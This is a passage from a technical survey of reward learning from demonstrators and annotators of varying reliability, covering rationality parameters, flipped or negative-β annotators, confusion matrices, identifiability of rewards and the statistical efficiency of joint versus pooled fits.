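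ρ(s, i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f(s) · ω_i))

and the demonstrator's policy mixes the good policy π* with random choice:

π_i(a | s) = ρ(s, i) π*(a | s) + (1 − ρ(s, i)) / (number of actions)

Suppose washing dishes needs only the first skill and vacuuming only the second, and a demonstrator has levels of 3 and −3 in them. Their expertise is then 0.95 for washing dishes and 0.05 for vacuuming. If each state has two actions and one is clearly right, they choose correctly 98% of the time when washing dishes and 52% when vacuuming. For continuous actions, such as steering angles, ILEED instead divides the variance of the good policy by the expertise ρ, so less expert demonstrators vary more around the same actions.

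The learner fits π*, f and the ω_i together by maximum likelihood. It needs each demonstration to be labelled with its demonstrator, but it doesn't need a model of the environment. If every ρ is 1, the method reduces to behaviour cloning. The learned policy can combine one demonstrator's dishwashing with another's vacuuming, and so outperform both.

ILEED cannot represent a demonstrator who does worse than random choice relative to π*. Because it has no reward, the random part of the policy is as likely to produce a disastrous action as a harmless one. The learner can also confuse randomness in a good policy with a demonstrator's lack of expertise. A good policy that picks an action 90% of the time, followed at full expertise, produces the same behaviour as one that always picks that action, followed at an expertise of 0.8. Beliaev and colleagues show that states which share skills can resolve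 this ambiguity if the learner has the right f.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, keep the Boltzmann rule and let β depend on the comparison q that the annotator sees:

β_i(q) = a × exp(−‖b (g(q) − c_i)‖²)

The function g summarises the two trajectories being compared, c_i is the centre of annotator i's specialty, and b controls how quickly expertise falls with distance from that centre. Because β depends on the pair, the model can represent someone who can rank soups and rank cakes but cannot say whether a soup is better than a cake. Every annotator may have a low β on such comparisons, in which case asking for them wastes effort.

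Daniels-Koch and Freedman specified these functions by hand for four simulated annotators and gave them to the learner. On a simulated walking task, the final reward was 890 when the learner always asked the annotator with the highest β, and 259 when it chose annotators at random. With real people, the learner would have to estimate β_i(q), which they left to future work. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) reports that Czempin and colleagues have since learned a context-dependent β along with a neural reward, for annotators whose β is never negative.

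### Negative β

Dropping the requirement that β_i ≥ 0 lets the model represent people who systematically choose the worse option. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, derive this from a picture of how people judge. Each time user u looks at an item with true score s, they perceive

z = s + ε / γ_u

and they rank the items by what they perceive. A larger γ_u means less noise. If ε follows a Gumbel distribution, comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model with β = γ_u. If ε is normal, they follow a closely related model that Thurstone proposed in 1927. Now suppose an adversarial user ranks items by C − s, for some constant C. Substituting this into the comparison formula gives the same result as changing the sign of γ_u. So the size of γ_u measures how consistent the user is, and its sign tells whether to trust them. At γ_u = −2,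 a user picks the better of two items only 12% of the time when the gap is 1.

An annotator can have a negative β without malice, for example by misreading the instructions and thinking that 1 is the top score. A learner that reverses this annotator's answers gets as much information from them as from a correct annotator's. In the two-action example of the previous section, allowing negative β would let the correct ranking fit even the people who chose the better action 30% of the time. But the opposite ranking, with every sign reversed, would fit equally well, so the learner needs some other way to choose between the two rankings.

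Shejole and colleagues fit signed values by expectation–maximisation (EM), a procedure that alternates between filling in unobserved quantities and re-estimating the parameters. Let d be the current reward of a comparison's winner minus that of its loser. EM first gives each comparison a weight

κ = tanh(βd / 2) / (2βd)

κ is 0.25 when the current estimates make the outcome a coin flip, and 0.12 when they imply odds of about 55 to 1. The annotator's new β is then Σd / (2 Σκd²), summed over their comparisons, and the new rewards come from solving a similar set of linear equations. β is negative when Σd is negative, which happens if the annotator usually chooses an item with a much lower reward than the alternative. No round lowers the likelihood, but the procedure can stop short of the global maximum.

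Hosseini and colleagues use gradient steps instead, so that a neural network can represent the reward. Their trust parameter α_k plays the role of β and has the same gradient as β_i in the joint fit, but it can fall below zero if an annotator consistently disagrees with the current reward. If an annotator answers at random, the updates move α_k towards zero on average. Hosseini and colleagues also squash each trust value into the range from −1 to 1, then divide them all by the largest one. Otherwise, a very consistent annotator's trust could grow so large that a few surprising answers from them would dominate the reward.

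The method is limited because each person's β has a single sign that applies to everything they do. In simulations by Hosseini and colleagues, an annotator who reversed their answers only some of the time ended up with trust near zero or slightly above it, so the learner mostly ignored them. For sequences of actions, a negative β also turns the soft maximum in the Bellman equations into a soft minimum. The model then describes someone who plans several steps ahead to reach bad outcomes, which fits a saboteur better than a novice.

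### Flipped answers

Crowd-BT takes a different approach. The annotator forms a preference by the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, then reports it correctly with probability q_i and reverses it otherwise:

P(first preferred) = q_i p + (1 − q_i)(1 − p), where p is the Bradley–Terry probability

This is the ordinary model when q_i = 1. The answers are random when q_i = 0.5 and all reversed when q_i = 0. The next table compares an annotator who flips 20% of answers with one who never flips but whose β is low enough to give the same error rate at a gap of 1.

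| Reward gap | Errors at β = 1, no flips | Errors at β = 1, 20% flips | Errors at β = 0.57, no flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 43% | 43% |
| 1 | 27% | 36% | 36% |
| 3 | 5% | 23% | 15% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 20% | 3% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 20% | 0.3% |

The two annotators behave almost identically on hard choices, where the gap is small and flipping has the same effect as a β of 2q − 1, here 0.6. As choices get easier, the flip rate stays at 20%, so the total error rate levels off at 20%, whereas an annotator with a low β makes almost no errors once the gap is large.

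A learner that uses the wrong model can therefore misjudge people. Suppose the flipping annotator answers 100 comparisons with a gap of 10 and gets 20 wrong. The only β that fits is 0.14, which predicts a 47% error rate at a gap of 1, although this annotator's rate there is only 36%. The learner would nearly ignore someone who has good judgement but is sometimes careless. If the learner can also change the reward, it may shrink large gaps instead, to make the careless errors more probable.

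Answering at random part of the time is a special case of flipping answers. Guessing on 40% of comparisons gives the same probabilities as flipping 20%, since half of the guesses are right. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* describes an annotator who is either fully committed or labelling at random, and another with a low β. With two actions, ILEED's formula also reduces to the flipping model, with ρ = 2q − 1, but q cannot go below 0.5.

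Inattentive people may not guess evenly, however. They may click on whichever answer is on the left. Shejole and colleagues describe FactorBT, a 2019 model by Bugakova and colleagues that replaces the flipped term with a response to irrelevant features of the page:

P(first preferred) = q_i p + (1 − q_i) / (1 + exp(−b_i · x))

Here x contains variables such as screen position, and b_i measures how strongly they sway annotator i. This works only for distractions that someone thought to record.

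Jin and colleagues object that flips do not fit Thurstone's account, in which errors come from noisy perception of each item. They also note that Crowd-BT does not extend easily to rankings of more than two items, because such rankings can be wrong in many ways. Dividing the noise by γ_u works for any number of items. But people do press the wrong button or answer without reading, and a low β describes those errors poorly. A model with both parameters could separate the two kinds of error, given enough easy and hard comparisons from each person.

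### Confusion matrices

Dawid and Skene's approach allows different error rates for different true answers. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to comparisons of chatbot answers with three possible labels: first better, tie and second better. Each annotator j has a *confusion matrix*, whose entry C_j(t, k) is the probability that they report k when the true label is t. With three labels, each matrix has six free parameters. It can represent someone who reports a tie whenever the choice feels awkward, which neither β nor a flip rate can.

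Nobody observes the true labels, so Huang and colleagues use EM:

1. For each comparison, compute the probability of each true label t. It is proportional to how common t is overall, times C_j(t, k) for every annotator j who reported a label k.
2. Re-estimate each C_j(t, k) as the share of comparisons with true label t on which annotator j reported k, counting each comparison in proportion to its probability of being t.
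3. Re-estimate how common each label is, and repeat.

For example, suppose ties are excluded and the two remaining labels are equally common. One annotator, who is right 90% of the time, prefers the first answer, while two others, each right 60% of the time, prefer the second. The products are 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 for the first answer and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 for the second, so the first is better with probability 80%, even though most of the annotators preferred the second. In the next step, this comparison counts as 0.8 of a correct answer for the first annotator and 0.2 for each of the others.

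The method estimates labels rather than rewards. Huang and colleagues use these labels to train the chatbot, giving more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agree. The method also needs several people to judge the same comparison. This rarely happens with demonstrations. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues point out that two demonstrators may never visit the same state.

Huang and colleagues' model has no term for the difficulty of a comparison. When it assigns each of the two answers a probability of 50%, every annotator who chose one of them gets half a correct answer and half an error. This lowers a good annotator's estimated accuracy, although Huang and colleagues say that their reliability scores do not unfairly penalise annotators who get ambiguous comparisons. GLAD, which Whitehill and colleagues proposed in 2009 for image labels, includes difficulty. In GLAD, a labeller is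 correct with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−expertise × easiness)). This is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with the easiness of the image in place of the reward gap, and as Hosseini and colleagues note, expertise can be negative there too.

### Confidence scores

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*, do not model demonstrators at all. Their method, CAIL, gives every recorded state-action pair a confidence score c(s, a) and trains on the reweighted data:

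p_new(s, a) = c(s, a) × p(s, a)

where p is the distribution of pairs in the demonstrations. Likelihood cannot set these scores, because nothing in them predicts what a demonstrator will do. CAIL instead needs a small set of demonstrations that someone has ranked from best to worst. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Make a trial update of the learner, using the current scores as weights.
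2. Check how well the trial learner reproduces the ranking, and adjust the scores in the direction that would have improved the match.
3. Update the learner properly with the new scores.

Ranking a few demonstrations is easier than scoring them all by hand, which some earlier methods required. Zhang and colleagues observe that these scores also depend on the scorer, since a cautious person may score the same demonstration lower than an optimist would. CAIL also scores individual steps, so it can keep the good first half of a demonstration that ends in failure, without knowing who produced it.

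A weight only changes how much a demonstrator's data counts, whereas β also changes what the learner expects the demonstrator to do. On the robot's track, the veteran ended 19 of 20 steps at the dock and the novice 13 of 20. If the novice's steps get a weight of 0.2, the weighted share of dock steps is (19 + 2.6) / (20 + 4), or 90%. With weights, the learner can recover the veteran's 95% only by discarding the novice's steps. A joint fit can recover it while keeping them.

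## What the data can and cannot determine

With enough recordings, a learner can estimate each demonstrator's policy as precisely as needed. But many combinations of reward and noise parameters produce exactly the same policies, so more recordings of the same kind cannot show which combination is correct. Several parameters of the joint model are therefore not *identifiable*, meaning that even unlimited data from the model would not determine them uniquely.

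Ambiguity about the reward is sometimes harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in that use. Planning requires only the right ranking of policies, so it can tolerate ambiguities that would mislead an economist measuring how much people value something.

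### Scale

Behaviour depends only on the product of β_i and r, so multiplying every β by a positive number c and dividing the reward by c doesn't change anyone's choices. In the track example, doubling the dock reward and halving both βs fits the data equally well. The data do determine the ratio of the veteran's β to the novice's, which is 4.8 either way.

This ambiguity doesn't affect planning, even in a new environment, because rescaling a reward never changes which policy is best. It matters if someone adds the learned reward to a cost in fixed units, such as money, or compares rewards learned from separate datasets.

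The simplest way to set the scale is to hold one demonstrator's β at 1. This works badly if that person acts almost at random, because the fitted reward is then close to zero and everyone else's β is very large. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) instead fixes the size of the reward by requiring the weighted average of its squared values to be 1. Kim and colleagues fix every β beforehand. This sets the scale, but it also fixes the ratios between the β values, which the data could have determined.

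Liu, Lu and Sun use the formula β(x) = ψ₀(x) + γ · ψ(x), where γ is a vector of fitted coefficients. ψ₀ sets the scale of β only if no linear combination of the functions in ψ equals ψ₀. For example, if ψ₀ is the constant 1 and ψ also includes a constant, the learner can still double β by changing γ.

### Sign

If β can be negative, so can c. Setting c = −1 flips the sign of the reward and of every β without changing the likelihood. A group of competent annotators would therefore produce the same data as a group of saboteurs under the reversed reward.

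This ambiguity is dangerous in every environment, because a planner that maximises the reversed reward selects the worst outcomes. Fixing the size of the reward doesn't help, since r and −r have the same size. Holding a trusted person's β at 1 fixes both the sign and the scale. If nobody is known to be trustworthy, the learner can assume that the average β is positive, but this gives the wrong sign when negative values of β outweigh positive ones.

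Liu, Lu and Sun allow β(x) to be negative, and their ψ₀ also settles the sign, but by assumption. Suppose ψ₀ is 1 and ψ(x) is zero for people with a typical background. Then β = 1 for these people, and if they in fact tend to choose the worse answer, the fitted reward is reversed.

Requiring every β to be at least 0 removes the exact symmetry, but the likelihood can still favour the wrong direction, as the earlier two-action example showed.

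### Shared reward or individual bias

In IRLEED, demonstrator i's behaviour depends only on β_i(θ + ε_i), where θ holds the shared weights and ε_i holds that demonstrator's errors. Suppose β is 1 for two drivers whose behaviour implies weights of −3 and −1 on left turns. The shared weight could be −2, with errors of −1 and +1. It could also be +4, with errors of −7 and −5, in which case left turns are desirable and both drivers are badly mistaken about them. In general, adding any vector v to θ and subtracting it from every ε_i leaves the likelihood unchanged.

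Since v can be anything, every value of θ maximises the likelihood, so the likelihood alone contains no information about θ. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that they cannot guarantee recovering the true reward.

The error terms also make each person's β ambiguous separately. The first driver's weight of −3 at β = 1 could equally be −1.5 at β = 2 with a different error, whatever the second driver's β is. So once the model includes error terms, the data no longer determine even the ratios between people's βs. With three drivers and four features, the model has 19 parameters, but the data determine only 12 numbers.

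Because θ is arbitrary, this ambiguity harms planning even in the original environment. IRLEED's penalty on ε_i resolves it by making θ the average of the perceived rewards. Beliaev and Pedarsani suggest comparing other penalties in future work. For example, with the βs fixed, a weak penalty on the absolute size of the errors would make θ the median, which a biased minority can move less than the average. A learner could also assume that one trusted demonstrator has no bias. Each choice assumes something about who makes which errors, and that assumption cannot be tested with the demonstrations.

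### Potential shaping

Another ambiguity remains even if there is only one demonstrator, with a known β and no bias. Rearranging the soft Bellman equations gives

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ × (expected V at the next state)

The learner can estimate the policy π from the demonstrations, but it never observes V. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proved that V can be any function of the state. Each choice of V gives exactly one reward, and all these rewards produce the same policy.

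Two such rewards differ by *potential shaping*. For some function Φ of the state,

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected Φ at the next state) − Φ(s)

When we add up the discounted rewards along a path, the intermediate values of Φ cancel, as the state values did in the derivation of the gradients. The only Φ term left is −Φ at the starting state, which the agent's actions cannot affect.

The next table applies this to the robot's track with γ = 0.9. Φ is always 0 on the left, and the column headings give its value on the right, where the dock is.

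| Step | Φ(right) = 0 (original) | Φ(right) = 10 | Φ(right) = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, move | 1 | 10 | −8 |
| Left, stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, stay | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Right, move | 0 | −10 | 10 |

The three rewards produce identical behaviour at every β. Under the last one, staying at the dock earns 2 per step, or 20 in total, which is more than the robot could get by leaving, even though this reward adds 10 for leaving the dock and subtracts 8 for going there.

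The track has four rewards, but the policy gives only two independent probabilities, one for each position, so two values remain free. Cao and colleagues show that the number of free values always equals the number of states. If β is also unknown, there is one more free value.

According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), Magnac and Thesmar established the same ambiguity in 2002 for dynamic discrete choice, the economists' version of the soft Bellman model. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to very general states and actions, and adds that the rewards of actions and states that never occur are also unconstrained. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives the same ambiguity when the Boltzmann rule uses ordinary optimal values, so the problem does not come from using soft values.

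Comparisons of chatbot answers involve no next state, so shaping reduces to adding a separate constant to the reward for each prompt. This doesn't affect which answer to a given prompt is best, but we cannot determine from comparisons within prompts whether a good answer to a medical question has a higher reward than a good answer to a legal one.

The usual remedy is to pick one reward from each family by convention. Zhu and colleagues *centre* the reward, choosing the shaped version whose average over actions is zero in every state. On the track, this gives 0.5 for a step that ends at the dock and −0.5 for any other step. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares criterion instead, and *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses prior assumptions that the reward is sparse or has low rank.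 Conventions like centring make the answer unique, but they are not evidence that the demonstrator has that particular reward.

### When the environment changes

Shaping does not change the best policy in the environment where the demonstrators acted, but it can if the discount factor changes. For example, a planner that uses the last reward in the table with γ = 0.5 leaves the dock to collect 10 immediately and never returns. Under the original reward with the same γ, it would stay at the dock.

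A learned reward can also lead to bad plans when the transition probabilities change. The shortcut described earlier yields 10 or −20 with equal probability, which averages −5. A soft-optimal demonstrator responds only to this average, so a reward of −5 for both outcomes explains the behaviour equally well. Skalse and colleagues call this change to the reward *S′-redistribution*, where S′ stands for the next state. If road repairs raise the chance of the good outcome to 90%, the shortcut is worth 7 on average, but a planner that learned −5 for both outcomes would still avoid it.

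Cao and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people's decision rules change when government policy changes. To predict what people will do after such a change, we need to know their preferences, not only how they behave now.

### What a second β adds

A second demonstrator might seem to help, since a second policy means more equations. But if the two people differ only in β, almost all of these equations are redundant. Multiplying the formula for r by β_i gives, for each person,

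β_i r = log π_i + (a shaping term)

Centring both sides removes the shaping term:

β_i × (centred r) = centred log π_i

The first person's policy therefore determines β₁ times the centred reward, and the second person's policy determines β₂ times the same centred reward. The second result is the first multiplied by β₂/β₁, so the learner gains only this ratio from the second person. Every reward that fits the first person also fits the second once β₂ has the right value. Each additional person would add another ratio and leave the set of possible rewards unchanged. This assumes that the first person does not choose entirely at random, since such a policy fits any reward at β = 0.

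The redundant equations allow a check on the model. In the earlier example, the veteran charged 95% of the time and delivered parcels 95% of the time, while the novice did each 65% of the time, so a single ratio of 4.8 between their β values explains both choices. Had the novice charged 65% of the time but delivered 90% of the time, the ratio would have been 4.8 for charging and 1.3 for parcels, so the two people could not have shared one reward and differed only in β.

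Zhu and colleagues study trajectories that are not labeled by demonstrator, each generated from one of several rewards combined with one of several noise levels. They assume a known environment in which every state is reachable from every other, and no individual bias terms. They show that once the scale and the shaping are fixed by convention, long enough trajectories determine how many rewards and noise levels there are, their values, and how common each combination is. For two rewards and two noise levels on a grid of 80 cells, 639 steps per trajectory are enough in theory. In simulations with 300 trajectories of 1,000 steps, their method found the right numbers of rewards and noise levels in 90% to 100% of runs, depending on the setting.

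### Different horizons and different surroundings

Demonstrators narrow down the reward much more if the same actions have different consequences for them. Cao and colleagues prove that two demonstrators with the same reward and the same known β can determine it up to an added constant, if their discount factors or transition probabilities differ in the right way. Each demonstrator's policy gives a formula for r that contains that demonstrator's unknown V. Setting the two formulas equal gives one linear equation for each state and action. If these equations determine either V up to a constant, substituting that V into its formula gives the reward, also up to a constant.

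Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into an easily checked condition for two demonstrators. Let T¹_a and T²_a be their transition matrices under action a, γ₁ and γ₂ their discount factors, and I the identity matrix. The condition uses a matrix formed by placing I − γ₁T¹_a and I − γ₂T²_a side by side for each action and stacking the resulting rows of blocks. With n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2n − 1. If the demonstrators differ only in β, the left and right halves of the matrix are identical, so its rank is only n.

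Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, and all of them met the condition. A 100-cell grid in which one demonstrator's movements were more random than the other's also met it, as did the same grid with two different discount factors.

These results require the learner to know the discount factors, which is rarely realistic. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of intensive-care doctors who take patients off ventilators sooner or later depending on how far ahead they plan. In a small test problem with two experts, every pair of discount factors that the paper tried fitted the behaviour perfectly, each with its own unique reward. About 40% of these rewards transferred poorly to new tasks. With three experts, only the true discount factors fitted, in this problem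 and in two others. Adding a third expert with an unknown discount factor can therefore rule out wrong rewards, but adding a third demonstrator who differs only in β cannot.

However, an unknown β can undo the benefit of different discount factors. Suppose two robots on the track have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, and both choose the better action 73% of the time. The original reward fits this behavior with β = 1 for both. A different reward also fits, with β = 1 for the first robot and 0.71 for the second: 1.9 for moving to the dock, 0 for staying on the left, 0.9 for staying at the dock and −1 for leaving it. Larger problems can have more equations than unknowns. With 100 states and four actions, there are 400 equations for 200 unknown values and two unknown βs, although some of the equations may be redundant.

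Some parts of a reward cannot be determined, however many demonstrators there are. If a sailor gets an extra reward of 5 on every sunny day, whatever they do, the bonus never affects their decisions. Rolland and colleagues prove that the full reward is never identifiable when the state includes a variable, such as the weather, that evolves independently of everything else, including the agent's actions.

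Planning in a new environment may still be possible when the data do not identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward compatible with the observed demonstrators gives an optimal policy in the new environment if watching another demonstrator there would not narrow the set of possible rewards further. They tested this on a grid where wind pushes the agent. Demonstrations from four experts, each with a different distribution of wind directions, did not identify the reward but were enough to plan for any other distribution.

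Restricting the form of the reward can also help. If the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, shaping is possible only when the shaping term is also a weighted sum of those features. Rolland and colleagues tried this on a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. With an unrestricted reward, the matrix for two versions of the model had rank 552, short of the 799 needed. When they restricted the reward to three features (sales, existing capital and investment), they could recover it exactly, with no unknown constant. This works only if the firm's true reward is a weighted sum of those three features.

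## Statistical efficiency

Once a convention fixes what the data cannot determine, such as the scale of the reward, more data bring the remaining estimates closer to the truth. *Statistical efficiency* concerns how precisely a method can estimate the reward from a given number of choices. Fisher information measures how much information one observation provides about a parameter, and no unbiased estimate from n independent observations can have a variance below 1 / (n × information). Statisticians call the maximum-likelihood estimate efficient because, under standard conditions, it reaches this limit in large samples.

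### What one choice reveals

Suppose a demonstrator with a known β chooses between two options, and the better one is worth Δ more. Write σ(x) for 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), so that the demonstrator picks the better option with probability p = σ(βΔ). Let y be 1 if they pick it and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of the choice has the following slope with respect to Δ:

β (y − p)

Fisher information is the variance of this slope. Since y has variance p(1 − p),

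information about Δ = β² σ(βΔ) σ(−βΔ)

The factor β² rises with β because a small change in the gap alters a sharp chooser's behaviour more. The factor p(1 − p) falls because a sharp chooser nearly always gives the same answer, and a predictable answer carries little information. The next table shows the result for a gap of 1.

| β | Error rate | Information per choice | Choices needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
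|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 0.01 | 10,100 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.20 | 510 |
| 2.4 | 8% | 0.44 | 230 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.17 | 600 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.005 | 22,000 |

The last figure is rough, since a demonstrator with β = 10 makes only about one error in 22,000 choices. Information peaks where βΔ is about 2.4 and the demonstrator makes errors 8% of the time. The most informative β is therefore 24 for a gap Δ of 0.1 and 0.8 for a gap of 3.

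On the robot's track, every step is a choice of this kind, and the gap is w. The veteran's β is 4.8 times the novice's, so if information depended only on β², each of the veteran's steps would be 23 times as informative as each of the novice's. The actual ratio is only 4.7 because the veteran so rarely errs.

### When a less rational annotator helps

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues found in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) that a learner can often learn more from a less rational annotator. If A is slightly better than B, a perfectly rational annotator always picks A, so the learner finds out which is better but not by how much. If the annotator sometimes confuses close options, their mistakes show that the gap is small. At β = 1, gaps of 1 and 2 give error rates of 27% and 12%, but at β = 10 both rates are below 0.01%, so the learner can hardly tell the gaps apart.

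This works only because β is known. Otherwise, the learner could not distinguish a small gap from a noisy annotator. It helps only when the size of the gap matters, such as when a planner must determine whether two deliveries are worth more than one charge. If the goal is just to identify the better of two options, a higher β is preferable.

Barnett and colleagues' Bayesian learner picks, for each question, the annotator whose answer should bring its beliefs closest to the truth on average. This is the annotator with the highest β when those beliefs are broad or give each option an equal chance of being better. When they give one option a fairly high probability of being better, an annotator with a lower β can be more useful.

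They tested this on simulated restaurant recommendations, with three features (cleanliness, vegan-friendliness and spiciness) and 21 annotators with β evenly spaced from 0 to 4. Across 100 questions, choosing annotators this way gave better estimates than always asking the most rational one, asking one at random, or always asking the one with β = 1. As expected, the learner chose annotators with high β first and moved to those with lower β later.

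But these "less rational" annotators still judged most pairs correctly. The feature weights ranged from −10 to 10, and two of the features from 1 to 10, so two random restaurants typically differed in reward by about 30. At that gap, even an annotator with β = 0.2, the lowest value above zero, picks the better restaurant 99.8% of the time. The experiment therefore supports asking people who make mistakes on close calls, which is a weaker conclusion than that unreliable people are valuable.

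### The cost of pooling

Fisher information can also be used to calculate how much efficiency a learner loses by ignoring differences in β. The following calculation, which does not come from a published source, assumes that all demonstrators make the same number of choices, that the learner knows each β, and that the gaps are small enough for p(1 − p) to be close to 1/4. A choice by demonstrator i then carries information β_i² / 4, so a learner that uses the β values gets an average of (mean of β²) / 4 per choice.

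A pooled fit uses only the overall share of correct choices. For small gaps, demonstrator i is right with probability of about 1/2 + β_iΔ/4, so the expected share is 1/2 + β̄Δ/4, where β̄ is the mean of the β values. With n choices, the observed share has a variance of about 1/(4n). Solving for Δ multiplies the error by 4/β̄, so the estimate has a variance of 4/(nβ̄²), which corresponds to information of β̄²/4 per choice. Dividing one by the other gives

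data needed with pooling ÷ data needed without = (mean of β²) / β̄² = 1 + CV²

CV is the coefficient of variation of β, its standard deviation divided by its mean. For two demonstrators with β = 2 and β = 0.2, the mean is 1.1 and the mean square is 2.02, so the ratio is 2.02 / 1.1² = 1.67, and a pooled fit needs 67% more data. If half the demonstrators guess at random and the rest share one β, a pooled fit needs twice as much data. In the scale-heterogeneity model of Fiebig and colleagues, the ratio at τ = 1 is e, or about 2.7. Negative values of β can make the ratio much larger because opposing answers cancel, and with β = 1 and β = −0.8 it is 82.

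Without the small-gap approximation, the same calculation for β = 2 and β = 0.2 gives a ratio of 1.67 at a gap of 0.1, 1.81 at 0.5, 2.25 at 1 and 2.98 at 2. The ratio then falls to 1.71 at a gap of 3, where the more precise demonstrator is almost always right, so their choices provide little information. The formula is therefore accurate for small gaps and usually too low for moderate ones.

These ratios assume that the pooled learner can convert the overall share into the correct gap. An ordinary pooled fit at β = 1 cannot do this when the gaps are large. For the same two demonstrators, it estimates a gap of 1 as 0.92 and a gap of 3 as 1.53, however much data it has, so the second gap looks only 1.7 times as large as the first rather than 3 times.

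Jin and colleagues' simulations allow an independent check. Nine simulated users compared 20 items whose true scores lay between 0 and 1. Three users were precise and six were noisy, with β = 0.25. Jin and colleagues measured how well each fitted ranking agreed with the true one, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The next table compares a joint fit and a pooled fit on about 76 comparisons per user, and shows how much more data the pooled fit needed to match the joint one.

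| β of the precise users | Joint fit | Pooled fit | Extra data needed by pooled fit | 1 + CV² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.67 | 0.58 | about 2 times | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.66 | just under 3 times | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.71 | about 4 times | 2.7 |

The formula does well in the first row and is too low in the others, where β times the gap is often large. The joint fit had a harder task because it also had to estimate each user's β. When all nine users had β = 2.5, the extra parameters didn't help, and the joint fit did slightly worse than the pooled fit (0.81 against 0.82).

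### Estimating β along with the reward

If an annotator's β is unknown, their answers give no information about the overall scale of the reward, but they still show how large one reward gap is relative to another.

Suppose gaps are small, everyone answers the same mix of questions, and a convention fixes the average squared gap. The terms of the information matrix that link relative rewards to the β values are then zero, so in large samples the learner can estimate relative rewards as precisely as if it knew every β. With larger gaps, these terms are no longer zero, and the learner loses some precision.

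Liu, Lu and Sun worked out the general case for comparisons of chatbot answers. In their model, θ holds the reward weights and γ the coefficients of β(x), the function that predicts an annotator's β from their characteristics. The information about θ that remains after estimating γ is

I_θθ − I_θγ I_γγ⁻¹ I_γθ

The first term is the information the learner would have if it knew γ. The second is the information lost because γ is unknown. It depends on I_θγ, the block that describes how closely the effect of changing γ resembles the effect of changing θ. A learner that ignored the second term would report overly narrow intervals.

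The joint fit is also harder to compute, because its loss isn't convex in β and the rewards together. Suppose one annotator compares two answers whose rewards differ by w, and the data fit best when βw = 2. Then β = 2 with w = 1 and β = 1 with w = 2 both give the best fit. Halfway between them, at β = 1.5 and w = 1.5, the product is 2.25 and the fit is worse. The loss is therefore higher at the midpoint than at both ends, which can't happen with a convex loss.

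Liu, Lu and Sun show that the loss (the negative log-likelihood) is nevertheless *biconvex*, meaning convex in either θ or γ when the other is fixed. They use this structure in a method called alternating gradient descent:

1. Hold γ fixed and move θ one small step downhill.
2. Hold the new θ fixed and move γ one small step downhill.
3. Repeat both steps T times.

Their first theorem concerns convergence. If the starting values of θ and γ both lie within a certain distance of the truth, then with high probability

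total squared error ≤ ρᵀ b² + C / n

Here b bounds the initial distance, ρ is a number between 0 and 1 raised to the power T, C is a constant that depends on the required probability, and n is the number of comparisons. The first term, the error from stopping early, shrinks quickly. If ρ were 0.9, a hundred rounds would divide it by about 38,000. The second term, the error from limited data, is of order 1/n, so four times as many comparisons halve the typical error.

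The second theorem gives the distribution of the remaining error. If T grows somewhat faster than log n, the estimate is approximately normal around the truth, with variance equal to the inverse information matrix divided by n. The exact maximum-likelihood estimate has the same limiting distribution, so alternating descent from a good start is just as precise in large samples. This is useful because an algorithm is not guaranteed to find the exact maximum of a non-convex likelihood. The theorem also yields confidence intervals for rewards, which a system can use when choosing between answers.

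### Testing the confidence intervals

In 2,000 simulated trials with three reward weights and two noise coefficients, Liu, Lu and Sun checked how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true value.

| Comparisons | Coverage | Average interval length |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.958 | 2.55 |
| 400 | 0.948 | 1.64 |
| 600 | 0.952 | 1.26 |

The coverage is close to 95%, but the intervals are wide. The true parameters all lie between 0.25 and 0.5, so even with 600 comparisons a typical interval includes zero. Intervals for the rewards of particular answers are slightly less reliable. Their coverage is as low as 91.7% with 200 comparisons and 92.2% with 400, and is between 94.9% and 95.3% with 600.

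The simulated annotators were more varied than these figures suggest. Their β was x + x²/3 + x³/2, with x drawn from a standard normal distribution. β is negative whenever x is negative, so half of the annotators tended to prefer the worse answer. The learner could handle them because it knew the form of the function, including the first term, which determines the sign.

The theorems rest on several assumptions:

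- **A good start.** The theorems do not explain how to find starting values near the truth. In the simulations, values drawn at random between −1 and 1 were good enough.
- **Weak coupling.** The interaction between θ and γ must be small compared with the curvature of the loss in each. Otherwise, a step that improves one could undo progress on the other.
- **Linear models.** Both the reward and β must be linear in known, bounded features, and the number of features must not grow with the data. The simulated features were unbounded, so the good coverage there goes slightly beyond the theory.
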